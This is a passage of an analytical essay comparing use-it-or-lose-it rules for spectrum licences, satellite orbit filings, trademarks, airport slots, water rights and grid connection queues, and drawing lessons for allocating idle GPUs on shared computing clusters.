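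On 30 May EchoStar withheld about $326 million in interest. The timing fits Spiwak's warning, though it doesn't show that lenders had stopped lending to the company. EchoStar paid the interest within a month, and by early September it had agreed to sell licences to AT&T for about $23 billion and to SpaceX for about $17 billion. Carr then told FCC staff to find that EchoStar had met its build-out obligations, according to Fierce Network's *FCC ends investigation into EchoStar’s 5G build, spectrum use*.

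The FCC approved both sales on 12 May 2026. Its announcement, FCC (2026), called the frequencies "underused", eight months after Carr told staff to find the obligations satisfied. Both can be true, because the obligations concerned coverage, but together they suggest that the 70% test did not measure what the FCC cared about.

### What the new holder must prove

The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) on the SpaceX sale waives the duty to build a ground network. SpaceX must instead provide a usable satellite signal outdoors across 90% of the land in each licence area, so coverage is now measured by land area rather than population.

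| Deadline | Signal, relative to interference and noise | Share of the time it must be available |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2029 | 5 decibels | 70% |
| 30 November 2031 | 5 decibels | 80% |
| 30 November 2036 | 10 decibels | 90% |

SpaceX must also meet targets for upload speed and for how much data each satellite beam carries. It still certifies its own compliance, but it must support this with measurements, such as ground tests, network logs or data from users' phones, and the FCC must approve the measurement plan first. If SpaceX misses the first set of targets in an area, the final deadline there comes a year earlier. If it misses the second set, the deadline comes two years earlier. If it misses the final targets, it loses the licence for that area.

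This is a much better test than a declaration with a map, but it starts late. SpaceX complained in April 2025 that the frequencies were nearly idle, and its own first deadline falls more than four and a half years later. For the transition, the FCC also waived the rule that ends a licence after 180 consecutive days without service. That rule is weak anyway, since a mobile company can satisfy it by serving one subscriber who isn't affiliated with the company.

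The full transfer to SpaceX is due by 30 November 2027. Since approving the sale, the FCC has authorised 15,000 satellites for the phone service, according to Asianet Newsable's *T, TMUS, VZ Stocks Plunge After-Hours As SpaceX Buys 800 MHz Spectrum*.

EchoStar's network fared worse. DISH Wireless, the subsidiary that built it, and its affiliates spent more than $13 billion between 2020 and 2025. In September 2025 DISH Wireless began telling thousands of contractors and landlords that it no longer had to honour their contracts, and on 30 June 2026 it filed for bankruptcy. A federal judge has since released DISH from its promise to build and run a national network (Law360's *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment*). The FCC had made EchoStar put $2.4 billion into a fund for the companies that helped build the network. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) of 30 July ruled out a claim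 on that fund for $8.8 billion that one part of EchoStar had lent to another.

### Paper satellites

Governments file plans for their satellites with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, because no single country can hand out orbits. Priority goes to whoever files first, and later applicants have to coordinate with earlier ones to avoid interference. Filing is far cheaper than building a satellite, so countries filed for many systems that nobody was likely to launch, known as paper satellites. To limit this, the ITU cancels a filing if no satellite has brought it into use within seven years.

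The ITU's test of use for geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, requires a satellite able to transmit or receive on the frequency to stay at the filed position for 90 days in a row. The government must report this within 30 days of the end of that period (ITU). The satellite doesn't need any customers, because the test is about capability.

A study prepared for the ITU and published by Thailand's regulator, the NBTC, found satellites that had stayed at one position for slightly more than 90 days and then moved to another. Governments had used those stays to report that the frequencies were in use. The orbital data did not show why the satellites had moved.

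The trick is valuable because a holder may suspend a filing for up to three years after bringing it into use. A satellite that spends 90 days at each position and 30 days drifting to the next could visit nine positions and return to the first in 1,080 days. It would be back before the first suspension ran out, so it could keep other operators away from all nine positions.

Banning such moves would also stop an operator from sending a spare satellite to replace a broken one, so the ITU chose to require disclosure instead. Since 2015 a government has had to say whether the satellite brought another position into use in the previous three years, and where (ITU). The preamble to the 2019 version of the rule (ITU (2019)) says that there are legitimate reasons for moving a satellite, but that using one satellite for several positions in quick succession could waste spectrum and orbits.

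Large constellations in lower orbits created a bigger loophole, because a single satellite could secure a filing for thousands. A proposal published by the FCC before the ITU's 2019 conference quotes an earlier warning about a resurgence of paper satellites. The conference agreed on deployment milestones counted from the end of the seven years: 10% of the constellation within two years, 50% within five and all of it within seven (ITU). An operator can therefore take 14 years from filing to complete a constellation.

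An operator that misses a milestone loses only part of its filing. Missing the first milestone shrinks the filing to ten times the number of satellites in orbit, missing the second shrinks it to twice the number in orbit, and missing the third shrinks it to the number in orbit. A filing for 1,000 satellites with 40 in orbit at the first milestone would shrink to 400. This is more gradual than LUMI's flat 40% cut.

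In the ITU's public list of 15 April 2025, 12 of the 29 entries had a recorded result for the first milestone: seven had passed and five had not. Ten of the 29 had only one satellite deployed each, out of a combined 11,970 planned, though most of the ten had not yet reached the first milestone.

The four largest systems that passed did so with almost exactly the required number:

| Filing | Satellites planned | Satellites deployed | Share |
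|---|---|---|---|
| STEAM-1 (Norway) | 4,408 | 442 | 10.0% |
| L5 (Britain) | 2,692 | 279 | 10.4% |
| STEAM-2 (Norway) | 1,312 | 133 | 10.1% |
| MCSAT LEO (France) | 774 | 77 | 9.9% |

All four filings are probably so close to a tenth because the operators reported only as many satellites as the rule required. A cluster operator who set a threshold of 40% and asked teams to report their own use should expect many reports just above 40%.

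### Trademarks and the photograph of a T-shirt

An American trademark registration lists the goods and services that a mark covers, sorted into classes, and makes it harder for others to register similar marks for those goods and services. Between the fifth and sixth years, and again at each ten-year renewal, the owner must swear that the mark is in use on everything listed, apart from a few excused cases. But the owner need only send one example of use per class, such as a photograph of a label. A company that sells only T-shirts could support a registration that also lists hats, belts and shoes if it swore falsely that it used the mark on those too.

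In 2012 the US Patent and Trademark Office began a pilot audit of 500 randomly chosen registrations whose owners had filed this declaration. It asked each owner for proof of use on two more items per class. In 51% of cases the owner couldn't verify the use it had sworn to. In 35% the owner deleted goods or services, and in 16% the owner lost the registration because it didn't answer adequately. The margin of error is about 4 points either way.

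Many of these owners had probably just renewed an old list without reading it closely. Under a use condition, a careless renewal has the same effect as a dishonest one, because the goods stay on the register and block other people.

The office made the audits permanent in 2017. At first, an audited owner who had overclaimed could just delete the unused goods, so a false declaration carried little penalty. Since 2021, owners have had to pay $250 per class to delete goods after filing the declaration, while deleting them in the declaration itself is free.

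The Trademark Modernization Act of 2020 also made it cheaper for outsiders, such as small businesses that want an unused name, to challenge a registration. Since December 2021, anyone has been able to ask the trademark office to remove goods from a registration if the owner never used the mark on them, or had not done so by the date the law required. The fee was set at $400 per class, and the challenger must first make a reasonable search for signs of use. If the office finds the evidence good enough, the owner has to prove use. The older route, a cancellation case, can involve witnesses and exchanges of documents, much like a lawsuit.

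### Who should do the checking

Declarations are the cheapest check. They work on holders who would rather give up a right than lie about using it, but provide little information about other holders. GAO's 75% and the trademark office's 51% are hard to compare because one concerns licences and the other lists of goods, but only the trademark office's figure comes from asking for proof. Of these methods, only a random audit can estimate how common false claims are, because complainants choose their targets.

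An audit deters false claims only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a team values its idle GPUs at G credits and can keep them by claiming that they are in use. An operator audits a share a of such claims, takes back the GPUs when the claim is false and charges a fine F. The team's expected gain from lying is:

(1 − a) × G − a × F

A team no longer gains on average from lying once the fine F is greater than G × (1 − a)/a, where G is what the GPUs are worth to the team and a is the share of claims the operator audits. If the operator audits one claim in ten, the fine has to be more than nine times G, while an operator that audits every claim needs no fine.

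A cluster operator can audit nearly every claim that a GPU is running anything at all, because software can record each GPU's activity. Straight Path's brief installations and the 90-day satellite visits worked because regulators looked only at the moment of proof. A continuous record would have shown the equipment leaving. A computing centre therefore has little need for declarations or random samples to find idle chips.

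Operators can't tell from logs whether anyone needs the work, but they could check with something like the trademark audit. An operator could pick a few jobs at random each quarter and ask the team what they were for and what came of them. This takes staff time, and a team can still make up an answer, so the fine would have to be well above the value of the chips. But the audits would let the operator estimate how common sham use is.

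Rivals have the strongest motive to check whether a license holder is using its spectrum. SpaceX used its own satellite to measure EchoStar's use, while the FCC's usual process relied on EchoStar's own filings. The analyst Walter Piecyk described SpaceX as EchoStar's "self-appointed buildout watchdog" (Communications Daily's *SpaceX Seen as Benefactor in FCC Probe of EchoStars 5G Buildout* (2025)). The same motive is a reason to treat rivals' evidence with caution. SpaceX chose where to measure, and it later bought much of the spectrum it had complained about.

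Competitors can't tell whether an AI company is using its GPUs without seeing its logs, which the company has good reason to keep private. A cluster operator could get some of the benefit of competitors' scrutiny by letting anyone in the queue request a check on a reservation and then reading the logs itself. If the complainant got the freed chips, people would have a good reason to report idle ones, but also a reason to harass teams whose chips they wanted. Giving the chips to whoever is next in the queue would remove the reason for harassment but weaken the incentive to report. That seems the better choice on a cluster, where the operator can find most idle chips itself.

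The regulators' timetables are a poor guide for computing. Long deadlines and extensions make sense for a mobile network, which takes years and billions of dollars to build, and a company that loses its licence may be left with towers it can't use. GPUs are already installed when a team reserves them, and another team can often start using them within the hour. A team that leaves them idle for a month therefore needs a stronger justification than a company waiting for radio equipment that isn't on sale yet.

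## When use rules cause waste: airport slots and western water rights

A use-it-or-lose-it rule only adds to the waste if a team runs pointless jobs to keep its 300 idle GPUs. Critics of such rules say that airlines do this to keep take-off and landing rights, and that farmers in the western United States do much the same to keep water rights.

### How an airline keeps a slot

At the busiest airports, an airline needs a slot for each take-off and landing. A slot is the right to use the airport at a stated time on a stated day. The High Court judgment *Gatwick v Secretary of State for Transport* (Johnson, 2026) explains the slot rules that Britain inherited from the European Union. A coordinator hands out slots in series of at least five, all at the same time on the same weekday. An airline that uses at least 80% of a series in one season can keep it for the same season the next year. If it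 uses less, the whole series goes into a pool for other airlines. The summer season of 2026 lasted 30 weeks, so an airline with a weekly slot had to use it at least 24 times to keep the series.

The rule counts flights regardless of how many passengers they carry. It excludes slots the airline returns before a preseason deadline, and it excuses flights the airline could not operate for reasons outside its control, such as a closed airport.

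An airline that keeps using a series of slots can hold it indefinitely, so few good slots reach the pool. British Airways held 51% of Heathrow's slots for summer 2026, according to *Utilisation of the UK Governments alleviation related to fuel Situation (NS26)* (2026) by ACL, the British slot coordinator. In the United States, newer airlines complained to the FAA, the aviation regulator, that it had reserved 95% of slots at controlled airports for the airlines already there.

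These rights are valuable. A weekly Heathrow slot was worth £812,000, according to evidence in the Gatwick case. JetBlue paid $32 million for 16 slots, or $2 million each, at New York's LaGuardia airport after a 2011 deal between two larger airlines.

### Lufthansa's 18,000 flights

In late 2021, as the Omicron variant of Covid-19 reduced demand, Lufthansa's chief executive, Carsten Spohr, said the group would have to operate 18,000 "extra, unnecessary flights" that winter to keep its slots. City A.M.'s *Ryanair calls on EU to ignore ghost flights claims* quotes the interview. Greenpeace then scaled up Lufthansa's figure using the group's market share, about 17%, and estimated that European airlines would operate more than 100,000 such flights. The estimate depends on Spohr being right and on other airlines behaving like Lufthansa.

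A senior European Commission official said the Commission had no evidence of empty flights from any airline, including Lufthansa, RTÉ reported. The Commission had already lowered the slot-use threshold to 50% for that winter, and European air traffic was at 73% to 78% of its 2019 level. ACI EUROPE agreed in *EU rules on airport slot thresholds offer protection for airlines* (2022) that airlines had no good reason to fly empty planes, though it represents airports, which earn money from flights.

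The two sides were partly talking about different things. Ryanair told Lufthansa to sell the seats cheaply if it had too many, and Lufthansa replied that it had never spoken of ghost flights, only unnecessary ones, according to Business Traveller (2022). Bloomberg's *EU defends airline slot rules over Lufthansa ghost flights row* described the 18,000 flights as having no passengers. A half-full flight that the airline would rather have cancelled fits Spohr's description, but the Commission would not have counted it as empty.

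The Commission's traffic figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes any flights that airlines operated only to keep their slots. It is also an average, while the rule applies to each series of slots. An airline that flew 90% of one series and 40% of another would average 65% and still lose the second. However, airlines could apply for an exception when they couldn't operate a route.

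A nearly empty plane doesn't prove that the airline was protecting a slot. A European Commission report from 2020 found that planes were on average 44% full in early June and 56% full in mid-August, compared with 75% to 89% in the same period of 2019. The EU had suspended the use rule at the time, so airlines were flying half-empty planes for other reasons. *Ghostbusters*, a study of how full European flights were from 2017 to 2021, looked for abnormal flights by airline, route and airport. Such data can show where planes were unusually empty, but not why the airline flew them.

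Spohr's number is therefore a forecast from a company that wanted looser rules, and the denial came from the body that set them. Lufthansa probably flew some flights mainly to keep its slots, since it had a clear incentive to do so, but nobody in the dispute produced an independent count of such flights.

The EU raised its slot-use threshold to 64% for summer 2022 and 75% for the following winter, according to Air Freight News' *EU nations opt for compromise on airline slot rules this winter*. Britain used 50% and then 70% before returning to 80%.

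### Small planes and spare slots in America

An airline can also keep a slot by flying a small plane. GAO's *Slot-Controlled Airports* (2012) compared the four American airports that then had slots with other large airports, using schedules from one Thursday each in February and August 2011. Planes with 100 seats or fewer made up 29.3% of flights at the four airports and 16.4% elsewhere. After GAO adjusted for distance, type of airline, frequency of service and tourism, the odds that a flight used a small plane were still 75% higher at the four airports than at the others, and more than twice as high at LaGuardia.

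One airline scheduled more than 20 flights a day from LaGuardia to Philadelphia, 96 miles away, some of them ten minutes apart or less. The schedule looks like slot hoarding, but the airline said almost all the passengers were connecting to other flights and that it was competing with cars and trains.

GAO warned that its regression doesn't show that slot rules cause airlines to use small planes. Washington's Reagan National, one of the four airports, reserves some slots for small aircraft, and business travellers may prefer frequent flights to large planes. Fukui (2012) found that airlines with more slots used smaller planes, according to a later review, *Effects of the use-it-or-lose-it rule on airline strategy and climate* (Kösters, Meier and Sieg, 2023). That fits hoarding better, because an airline with many slots has more to gain from keeping rivals out. But airlines with many slots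 also tend to run hubs, which need small planes to bring in connecting passengers.

An earlier study by economists at the FTC (1991), the American competition regulator, points the other way. They examined slot use in May and June 1990, when airlines could buy and sell slots. They found no support in the data for either of the two theories of anticompetitive behaviour they tested, and they doubted that the FAA's proposed changes would increase slot use.

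GAO also found that airlines kept some slots without using them. The FAA lets an airline average its use over all the slots it holds in the same half-hour or hour. An airline with five slots can therefore fly four flights a day, rotate them among the five, and report 80% use of each. The US Department of Justice calls this "babysitting". An airline with one slot can't do it. The same would happen on a cluster that averaged use over all of a team's GPUs. A team with 400 GPUs could keep 80 idle without risking the loss of any, which a team with one GPU couldn't do.

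GAO recommended that the FAA check each slot separately. When GAO asked again in March 2026, the Department of Transportation had no update. The FAA did follow GAO's advice to collect better data on use. With new software, it found unused capacity at Newark, and in October 2016 it lifted the airport's slot limits, which let several airlines add flights. Better measurement can therefore free capacity without taking anything from current holders.

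### When a sham flight pays

GAO points out that an airline will fly an unneeded flight only if losing the slot would cost it more. Let V be what it is worth to the airline to keep its slots. Let t be the threshold, u the share of slots it would use anyway, N the number of slots, and c the loss on each extra flight after any fares. If u is below t, the airline gains from sham use when:

V > (t − u) × N × c

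Suppose an airline has 100 slots and must use 80% of them to keep them, but would otherwise use only 60. It would have to run 20 extra flights at a loss of €10,000 each, or €200,000 in total. If it values the slots at €500,000, it will run the extra flights, but if it values them at €150,000, it will give them up, as the rule intends.

For a weekly Heathrow slot over a 30-week summer, the same gap between 60% and 80% is only six flights, or €60,000. An airline could pay that every summer for more than ten years before the total reached the slot's value.

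The table shows how the first example changes under other rules.

| Rule | Extra flights | Cost of keeping all the slots |
|---|---|---|
| 80% threshold | 20 | €200,000 |
| 70% threshold | 10 | €100,000 |
| 64% threshold | 4 | €40,000 |
| 50% threshold | 0 | €0 |
| 80%, with 10 slots returned and left out of the count | 12 | €120,000 |
| 80%, with 10 slots returned and counted as used | 10 | €100,000 |
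| 80%, with 20 slots lent to an airline that flies them | 0 | €0, and the airline may earn rent |

Lowering the threshold can increase waste. At an 80% threshold, the airline that values its slots at €150,000 gives them up, and others can use them. At 70%, it spends €100,000 on ten sham flights and keeps all its slots. Sham flights are only sure to end if the threshold is at or below the airline's real use, but then the rule doesn't free any slots.

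Lending works better because another airline uses the slots. A right to sell also helps. The airline with slots worth €500,000 keeps only €300,000 of that value after paying for its sham flights, so it should accept any offer above €300,000. But if much of the slots' value to the airline comes from keeping a rival out, it won't lend or sell them to that rival.

Much of the incentive to run sham flights comes from the all-or-nothing penalty. In the example, 20 sham flights save slots worth €500,000, or €25,000 per flight. If the airline instead lost one slot for each flight below the required number, each sham flight would cost €10,000 and save a slot worth only €5,000. The airline would then run no sham flights, lose 20 slots and keep 80. NERSC's formula, which takes half the shortfall, discourages pointless jobs in a similar way.

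Sham flights have some benefits. In Kösters and colleagues' model, an airline with no competitors keeps its slots mostly by adding short flights on small planes. Passengers get more flights to choose from and the airport collects more fees, but the airline earns less, so the overall effect can be good or bad. The extra emissions from flights within Europe do little damage because a cap on total emissions forces cuts elsewhere. But the model has only one airline, so it leaves out any rival that might have put the slot to better use.

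### Returning slots without a penalty

Britain tested another remedy in 2026, after war in the Middle East had raised airlines' fuel costs by almost 40% and closed some airspace. The government let each airline return up to 10% of its slots at an airport for the summer, and again for the winter, without losing its right to them the following year. The airline had to give passengers at least 14 days' notice. It could return half of the summer allowance by early July and the rest by October, and the coordinator could lend returned slots to other airlines for the season, according to Clyde & Co's *No Landing for Gatwick’s Challenge* (2026).

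The government's stated reasons included the risk of ghost flights. Airports unanimously opposed the plan in the consultation. Gatwick's chief executive expected airlines to return their least profitable slots, costing the airport £28 million to £46 million. Gatwick sued to stop the scheme and lost.

Airlines returned few slots. ACL counted 5,276 returned by mid-July and another 2,288 by mid-October, together 0.8% of the 970,278 that airlines held for the season. Airlines based near the war came closest to the limits on returns. At Heathrow, Middle East Airlines returned 42 slots in the first round, its full allowance, and Qatar Airways returned 176 of the 177 it was allowed in the second. Virgin Atlantic returned 606 of its allowed 672 in the first round. Ryanair returned none at Manchester, where it held almost 29,000.

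This suggests that airlines did not use the scheme to drop unprofitable flights on the scale Gatwick feared. It also suggests that they ran few flights that summer just to keep their slots. The second conclusion is less certain, because an airline could already cancel up to a fifth of each series without returning anything.

The European Commission declined to offer similar relief, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Travel Extra's *Europe’s airports welcome Commission guidance on airport slot rules* reports that the Commission excuses cancellations caused by a fuel shortage, but not those caused by high fuel prices. Airlines that can't fly get relief, but those that could fly at a loss still have a reason to do so, which is to keep their slots.

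The United States has relaxed its slot-use rules the most. Until 30 October 2027, airlines can return up to 10% of their slots at New York's JFK and LaGuardia, and the FAA counts those slots as used. Other airlines can't use the returned slots in the meantime, according to *FAA Lets Airlines Keep New York Airport Slots Without Flying*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing. By the post's timeline, the ordinary 80% rule has applied for only about six and a half months since March 2020.

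The current waiver is a response to a shortage of air traffic controllers. The centre that handles New York's approaches has 129 fully trained controllers and needs 226, according to AVweb's *FAA Extends Northeast ATC Staffing Relief*. Lending the slots to rivals would restore the flights and defeat the waiver's purpose. But a waiver that officials renew every year turns a use condition into a firm reservation, which benefits only the airlines that already hold slots. If a cluster's operators excused users for leaving GPUs idle, the British version would be the better model, because other people could use the chips in the meantime.

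### Water in the western United States

In most of the American West, rights to stream water follow a system called prior appropriation, which ranks users by the date they first put the water to use. In a drought, the user with the oldest right takes their full amount before the next gets any.

Suppose a stream carries 100 units of water. Farm A has a right to 60 units dating from 1880, Farm B to 60 from 1910, and Farm C to 30 from 1950. Older rights are filled first, so when everyone wants water, A takes 60, B takes 40 and C gets none. If A needs only 30, B can take 60 and C gets 10. So an unused right doesn't necessarily leave water idle, much as a scheduler runs someone else's job when a project doesn't use its allocation. But C can't plan on the 10 units, because A may want them back next year.

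A western water right covers only beneficial use, such as irrigation, mining or city supply, and excludes waste. Holders can lose the right if they don't use it for five years in many states, or seven in Utah. Colorado instead requires that the holder meant to abandon the right, and presumes this after ten years without use unless the holder can show otherwise.

Critics say this leads farmers to use more water than their crops need. In the example, if A floods its fields with all 60 units to protect its right, C gets only whatever water drains back into the stream. A farmer who pays for better sprinklers might also fear losing the right to the water they save.

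States seldom take water rights away, however, as the legal scholar Janet Neuman concluded in a 1998 review of the law on beneficial use, waste and forfeiture. To enforce the rules, state agencies would need to watch thousands of ditches, and the law excuses many kinds of non-use, including a lack of water in the stream. Under a five-year rule, a farmer can also generally avoid losing the whole right by irrigating in one year out of five, so protecting it doesn't require heavy watering every summer.

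Over-watering also adds little to the value of a water right. When a farmer sells water for use elsewhere, the buyer can generally take only what the crops consumed, because the rest flowed back to other users. In 2016 the Colorado Water Institute explained this in a report on "use it or lose it" for farmers who thought they had to divert as much as possible. Old ditches and cheap water also lead to heavy watering, and would do so even without forfeiture.

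A farmer who wrongly expects to lose unused water rights may waste water to keep them. A rule that states rarely enforce can therefore free little water and still frighten some holders into using too much. A computing centre could make the same mistake by announcing harsh cuts and then granting nearly every exemption.

Several states have protected farmers who save water or let others use it:

- California treats water that a holder saves through conservation as if the holder had used it.
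- Oregon usually leaves a quarter of the saved water in the stream and lets the farmer use, lease or sell the rest.
- Idaho stops the forfeiture clock while a right is in the state's water bank, which leases it to others.
- Since 2013, Colorado has ignored reductions in use under approved conservation programmes when it calculates how much water a right has historically consumed.
- In 2012, Kansas ended forfeiture for unused groundwater in areas closed to new rights.

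The water saved by such protection is hard to measure because farmers are often paid as well. In 2023 a federal programme in the upper Colorado River basin paid about $16 million for roughly 38,000 acre-feet of savings (an acre-foot covers an acre of land one foot deep). This shows that farmers will use less water if paid, but not how many would have done so if they had been sure of keeping their rights but received no money.

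Kansas's approach makes sense for groundwater because water that a farmer leaves underground is mostly still there the next year. Unused GPU-hours can't be saved, so simply excusing nonuse wastes more with chips than with wells. Idaho's approach, which lets someone else use the resource while protecting the holder's right, therefore fits compute better.

### Why a pointless job is cheaper than an empty flight

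Faking use takes less with GPUs than with airport slots, because an empty flight needs a crew, fuel and a plane, while a pointless job needs only a short program and GPUs that the holder may already be paying for. If the team that uses 100 of its 400 GPUs must reach 80% use over a 30-day month, it has to fake 55% of 400 × 720 GPU-hours, which is 158,400. The cost depends on what the team pays for. The table is based on the assumptions that a busy GPU draws one kilowatt and that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

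| The team's terms | Cost per sham GPU-hour | Cost for the month |
|---|---|---|
| Free allocation | $0 | $0 |
| Fixed rent, and the team pays for electricity | $0.10 | about $16,000 |
| The same, but it could sublet idle GPUs at $4 an hour | $4.10 | about $650,000 |
| It pays only for hours used, at $6.03 | $6.03 | about $955,000 |

So sham use is cheapest in universities and inside AI companies, where teams often pay nothing, and it costs even less when credits are about to expire anyway. Groups at Google reportedly filled their quotas with low-value experiments. In this example, a right to sublet makes sham use about forty times as expensive, and no one has to check what the jobs are for.

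Pointless computing jobs are also harder to spot than empty planes, which airport staff can see and journalists can ask about. A job that only runs an endless loop helps nobody, whereas a flight the airline would rather have cancelled may still take some passengers where they want to go.

Compute has a large advantage over airport slots because a lender can get it back much sooner. An airline that lends a series of slots may not get it back until the season ends, while a team that lends its GPUs can have them back within minutes or, at worst, about an hour. An operator can count lent GPUs as used, so that a team can meet the usage threshold by lending them.

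Fast recall also reduces V, the value of holding on to the chips, so cautious researchers like those at Ai2 would have little reason to fake use even if faking it had no downside for them.

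## Deposits and milestones at the entrance: electricity grid queues

A cluster operator could also screen claims before granting them. A team that wanted to reserve 400 GPUs would first have to pay a deposit or prove that it was ready to use them, and a team with doubtful plans might then ask for fewer or not apply. Electricity grids are the best-documented case, because their operators have recently added such requirements to overcrowded queues. Many of the newest applicants are AI data centres.

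A power plant, large battery or data centre usually can't connect to the high-voltage grid until the grid operator has studied what new lines and equipment the connection needs. Applicants queue for the study and then for the construction. Operators measure the queue in gigawatts (GW). One GW is 1,000 megawatts (MW), and Britain's peak demand in 2025 was 45 GW.

### How first-come queues filled up

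American grid operators used to study most applications one at a time, in order of arrival, and each study assumed that the earlier projects would go ahead. Suppose a power line has room for 100 MW, and projects A, B and C each want to put 100 MW on it. A gets the free room. B has to pay for a $40 million upgrade, which also makes room for C. If A then withdraws, B no longer needs the upgrade, and C has to pay for it. The operator must redo both studies. If C can't afford $40 million and withdraws too, the operator must also restudy the projects behind it.

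A place in the queue cost little to hold and might become valuable, so developers had good reason to apply early and repeatedly. Grid companies complained that developers were "squatting" on several requests when only one would go ahead, according to K&L Gates' *Order No 2023 Interconnection Reform is Finally Here* (2023).

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tracks the American queues, and the American Public Power Association summarises its figures from July 2026. By the end of 2025, only 13% of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020 was operating, and developers had withdrawn 75%. More than 40% withdraw even after signing a connection agreement. In 2025 the median wait for an agreement was well over three years, and the median wait to start operating was more than five. Interconnection.fyi's *2024 to 2025 queue changes* gives a median wait of 5.9 years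 for plants that opened in 2025, up from 5.1 the year before.

The withdrawal rate doesn't measure how many applicants were speculators, because serious developers also withdraw when they can't get a permit, a loan or a buyer for their power.

### Order 2023 in the United States

The federal energy regulator, FERC, issued Order 2023 in July 2023 and clarified it in March 2024. Operators must now study projects in groups, called clusters, and divide the cost of upgrades among the projects in each. In the example above, A, B and C would share the $40 million from the start. A withdrawal still changes everyone's share, but the operator restudies the group once instead of redoing separate studies one after another.

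Developers also have to commit more at each stage, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *FERC Moves to Break the Interconnection Logjam* explains.

| Stage | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| Application | A $5,000 non-refundable fee, a study deposit, a first readiness deposit and exclusive rights to 90% of the site |
| Later studies | Fresh proof of rights to the site, and readiness deposits that rise to 10% of the project's share of upgrade costs |
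| Connection agreement | A deposit of 20% of those costs |
| Withdrawal | A penalty, which is higher later in the process |

The deposit percentages come from Linklaters' *FERC Adopts Major Interconnection Process Reforms*. A developer generally can't pay a larger deposit instead of proving that it controls the site. It can avoid the withdrawal penalty if its assigned costs rise by 25% from one cluster study to the next, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *FERC Issues Sweeping, Landmark Reforms to Generator Interconnection Processes*. It is sensible not to penalize a serious developer that withdraws because other people's decisions raised its costs.

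FERC originally proposed letting developers prove readiness in other ways, such as with a signed contract to sell their power. It dropped this idea after objections, according to Advanced Energy United's *Unpacking FERC Order No. 2023’s Implications for Interconnection Reform*. That left money and land as the main tests. These are easier to check than a contract, but they favour developers who already have both.

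The queues have shrunk since then. They peaked at nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023 and had fallen to 2,061 GW two years later, after developers withdrew over 750 GW in 2025. California's queue fell by half, from 363 GW in 2023 to 182 GW in 2026, and batteries accounted for more than half of the drop, according to S&P Global (2026).

It is hard to say how much of this is due to deposits. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* attributes the surge of withdrawals in late 2025 partly to changes in tax law and partly to large clusters in two regions reaching the point where developers had to decide whether to continue. Wind, solar and battery capacity in the queues fell that year while gas rose by 86%, which fits a change in the economics of renewable energy better than speculators leaving the queues in general. Withdrawals then slowed to 245 GW in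 the first half of 2026, and developers added 224 GW of new requests, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026).

A queue can also shrink without more projects being connected. California signed agreements for a record amount of capacity in 2025, but so did Texas, whose queue grew and whose main grid is outside FERC's jurisdiction. The waiting times of completed plants can't yet show whether the reform helped, because most plants that opened in 2025 applied in 2019 or 2020, before it took effect.

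### Britain's test of readiness and need

Britain went further and reordered its whole queue. Under a first-come, first-served rule, the queue had grown tenfold in five years to more than 700 GW of generation and storage, about four times what the country needs by 2030. On 8 December 2025 the system operator, NESO (2025), announced which projects would keep a place. Developers had to show that each project was ready, for example with planning permission or land rights, and that it fitted national energy plans.

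NESO's *Connections Reform Results* explains that need is judged against a limit for each technology, with separate limits by zone for solar, batteries and onshore wind. A wind farm in Scotland can be ready to build and still lose out because Scotland already has more wind in the queue than the plan calls for.

NESO kept 283 GW, with 132 GW for 2030 and 151 GW for 2035. More than 300 GW did not move forward, including 153 GW of batteries, according to Energy-Storage.news' *UK* (2025). Anthony at GridteamAI (2026) notes in a newsletter that much of the reduction came from developers who chose not to seek a firm offer. If they held back because they couldn't meet the tests, the request for evidence was enough to screen out many projects.

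Results are mixed for projects that stayed in the queue. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, says about 7.8 GW of projects are now due to connect six years earlier on average. But of 340 projects that had been promised a protected connection date, 210 will get a different date or connection point.

NESO also protected many batteries whose developers had already spent heavily on them. As a result, Britain has about 90 GW of batteries either operating or holding firm places, against a need of about 29 GW by 2035. Protecting existing holders is fair to people who relied on the old rules, but it means a new and better battery project can't enter unless much of that capacity leaves.

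Ofgem now favours requiring battery projects in the connection queue to put up a security, which they would lose if they left. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Ofgem Proposes New Commitment Fee To Tackle Battery Storage Queue Oversubscription* (2026), the security would start at £3,000 per MW and rise in steps to £25,000 over two and a half years, so a developer with a weak project would lose less by leaving early. The requirement would end once capacity was less than 25% above the target, which means about 54 of the 90 GW would have to leave the queue first.

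### Data centres join the queue

The British reform did much less about the queue of electricity users. Contracts for future demand rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a consultation on data centre connections. Of that, 97 GW was on the high-voltage transmission network. NESO's new pipeline in December still contained 99 GW of such demand.

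About 73 GW of the demand queue belongs to some 315 data centre projects, while Britain's existing data centres have a capacity of about 2 GW. Building the whole queue would cost £693 billion, nearly a quarter of Britain's annual output, so most of it can't be built any time soon.

Ofgem thinks land prices explain much of the rush to join the queue. A site becomes far more valuable once it has planning permission and a grid connection, and a place in the queue gives its holder the option to build without an obligation to do so. Some developers never intend to run a data centre. They secure land, permission and a connection, then sell them together, and one sale may pay for many failed attempts. Developers also switched at least 9 GW of transmission requests from batteries to data centres between May 2024 and August 2025.

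In July 2026 Ofgem proposed a deposit of £237,500 to £712,500 per MW for data centres of 40 MW or more, which is 2.5% to 7.5% of the average cost of building one. A 100 MW project would have to put up between £23.75 million and £71.25 million when it accepted a connection offer. It would get the deposit back when it connected to the grid and lose it if it gave up or broke the rules.

Projects of 10 MW or more would also have to pass milestones. Six months after the offer, a developer would need evidence of a credible customer or a plan to run the site itself. Later it would have to show that it had ordered electrical equipment with long delivery times, and then that it had the money and skill to finish. If it planned to lease or sell the site, it would need a binding contract with a customer by the last milestone. techUK's *Ofgem details proposals to remove speculation from the demand connections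 queue* (2026) reports that Ofgem rejected a test of developers' track records because it could keep newcomers out.

In October the government backed both measures, which were still proposals in late November. It also plans to help data centres it judges strategic get to the front of the queue, and may allow other developers' existing contracts to be transferred to them. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) notes that the government hasn't explained whether those developers would have to consent or would be compensated. Even a developer that has paid a large deposit can therefore hardly treat its place as a firm reservation.

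### Duplicate requests in America

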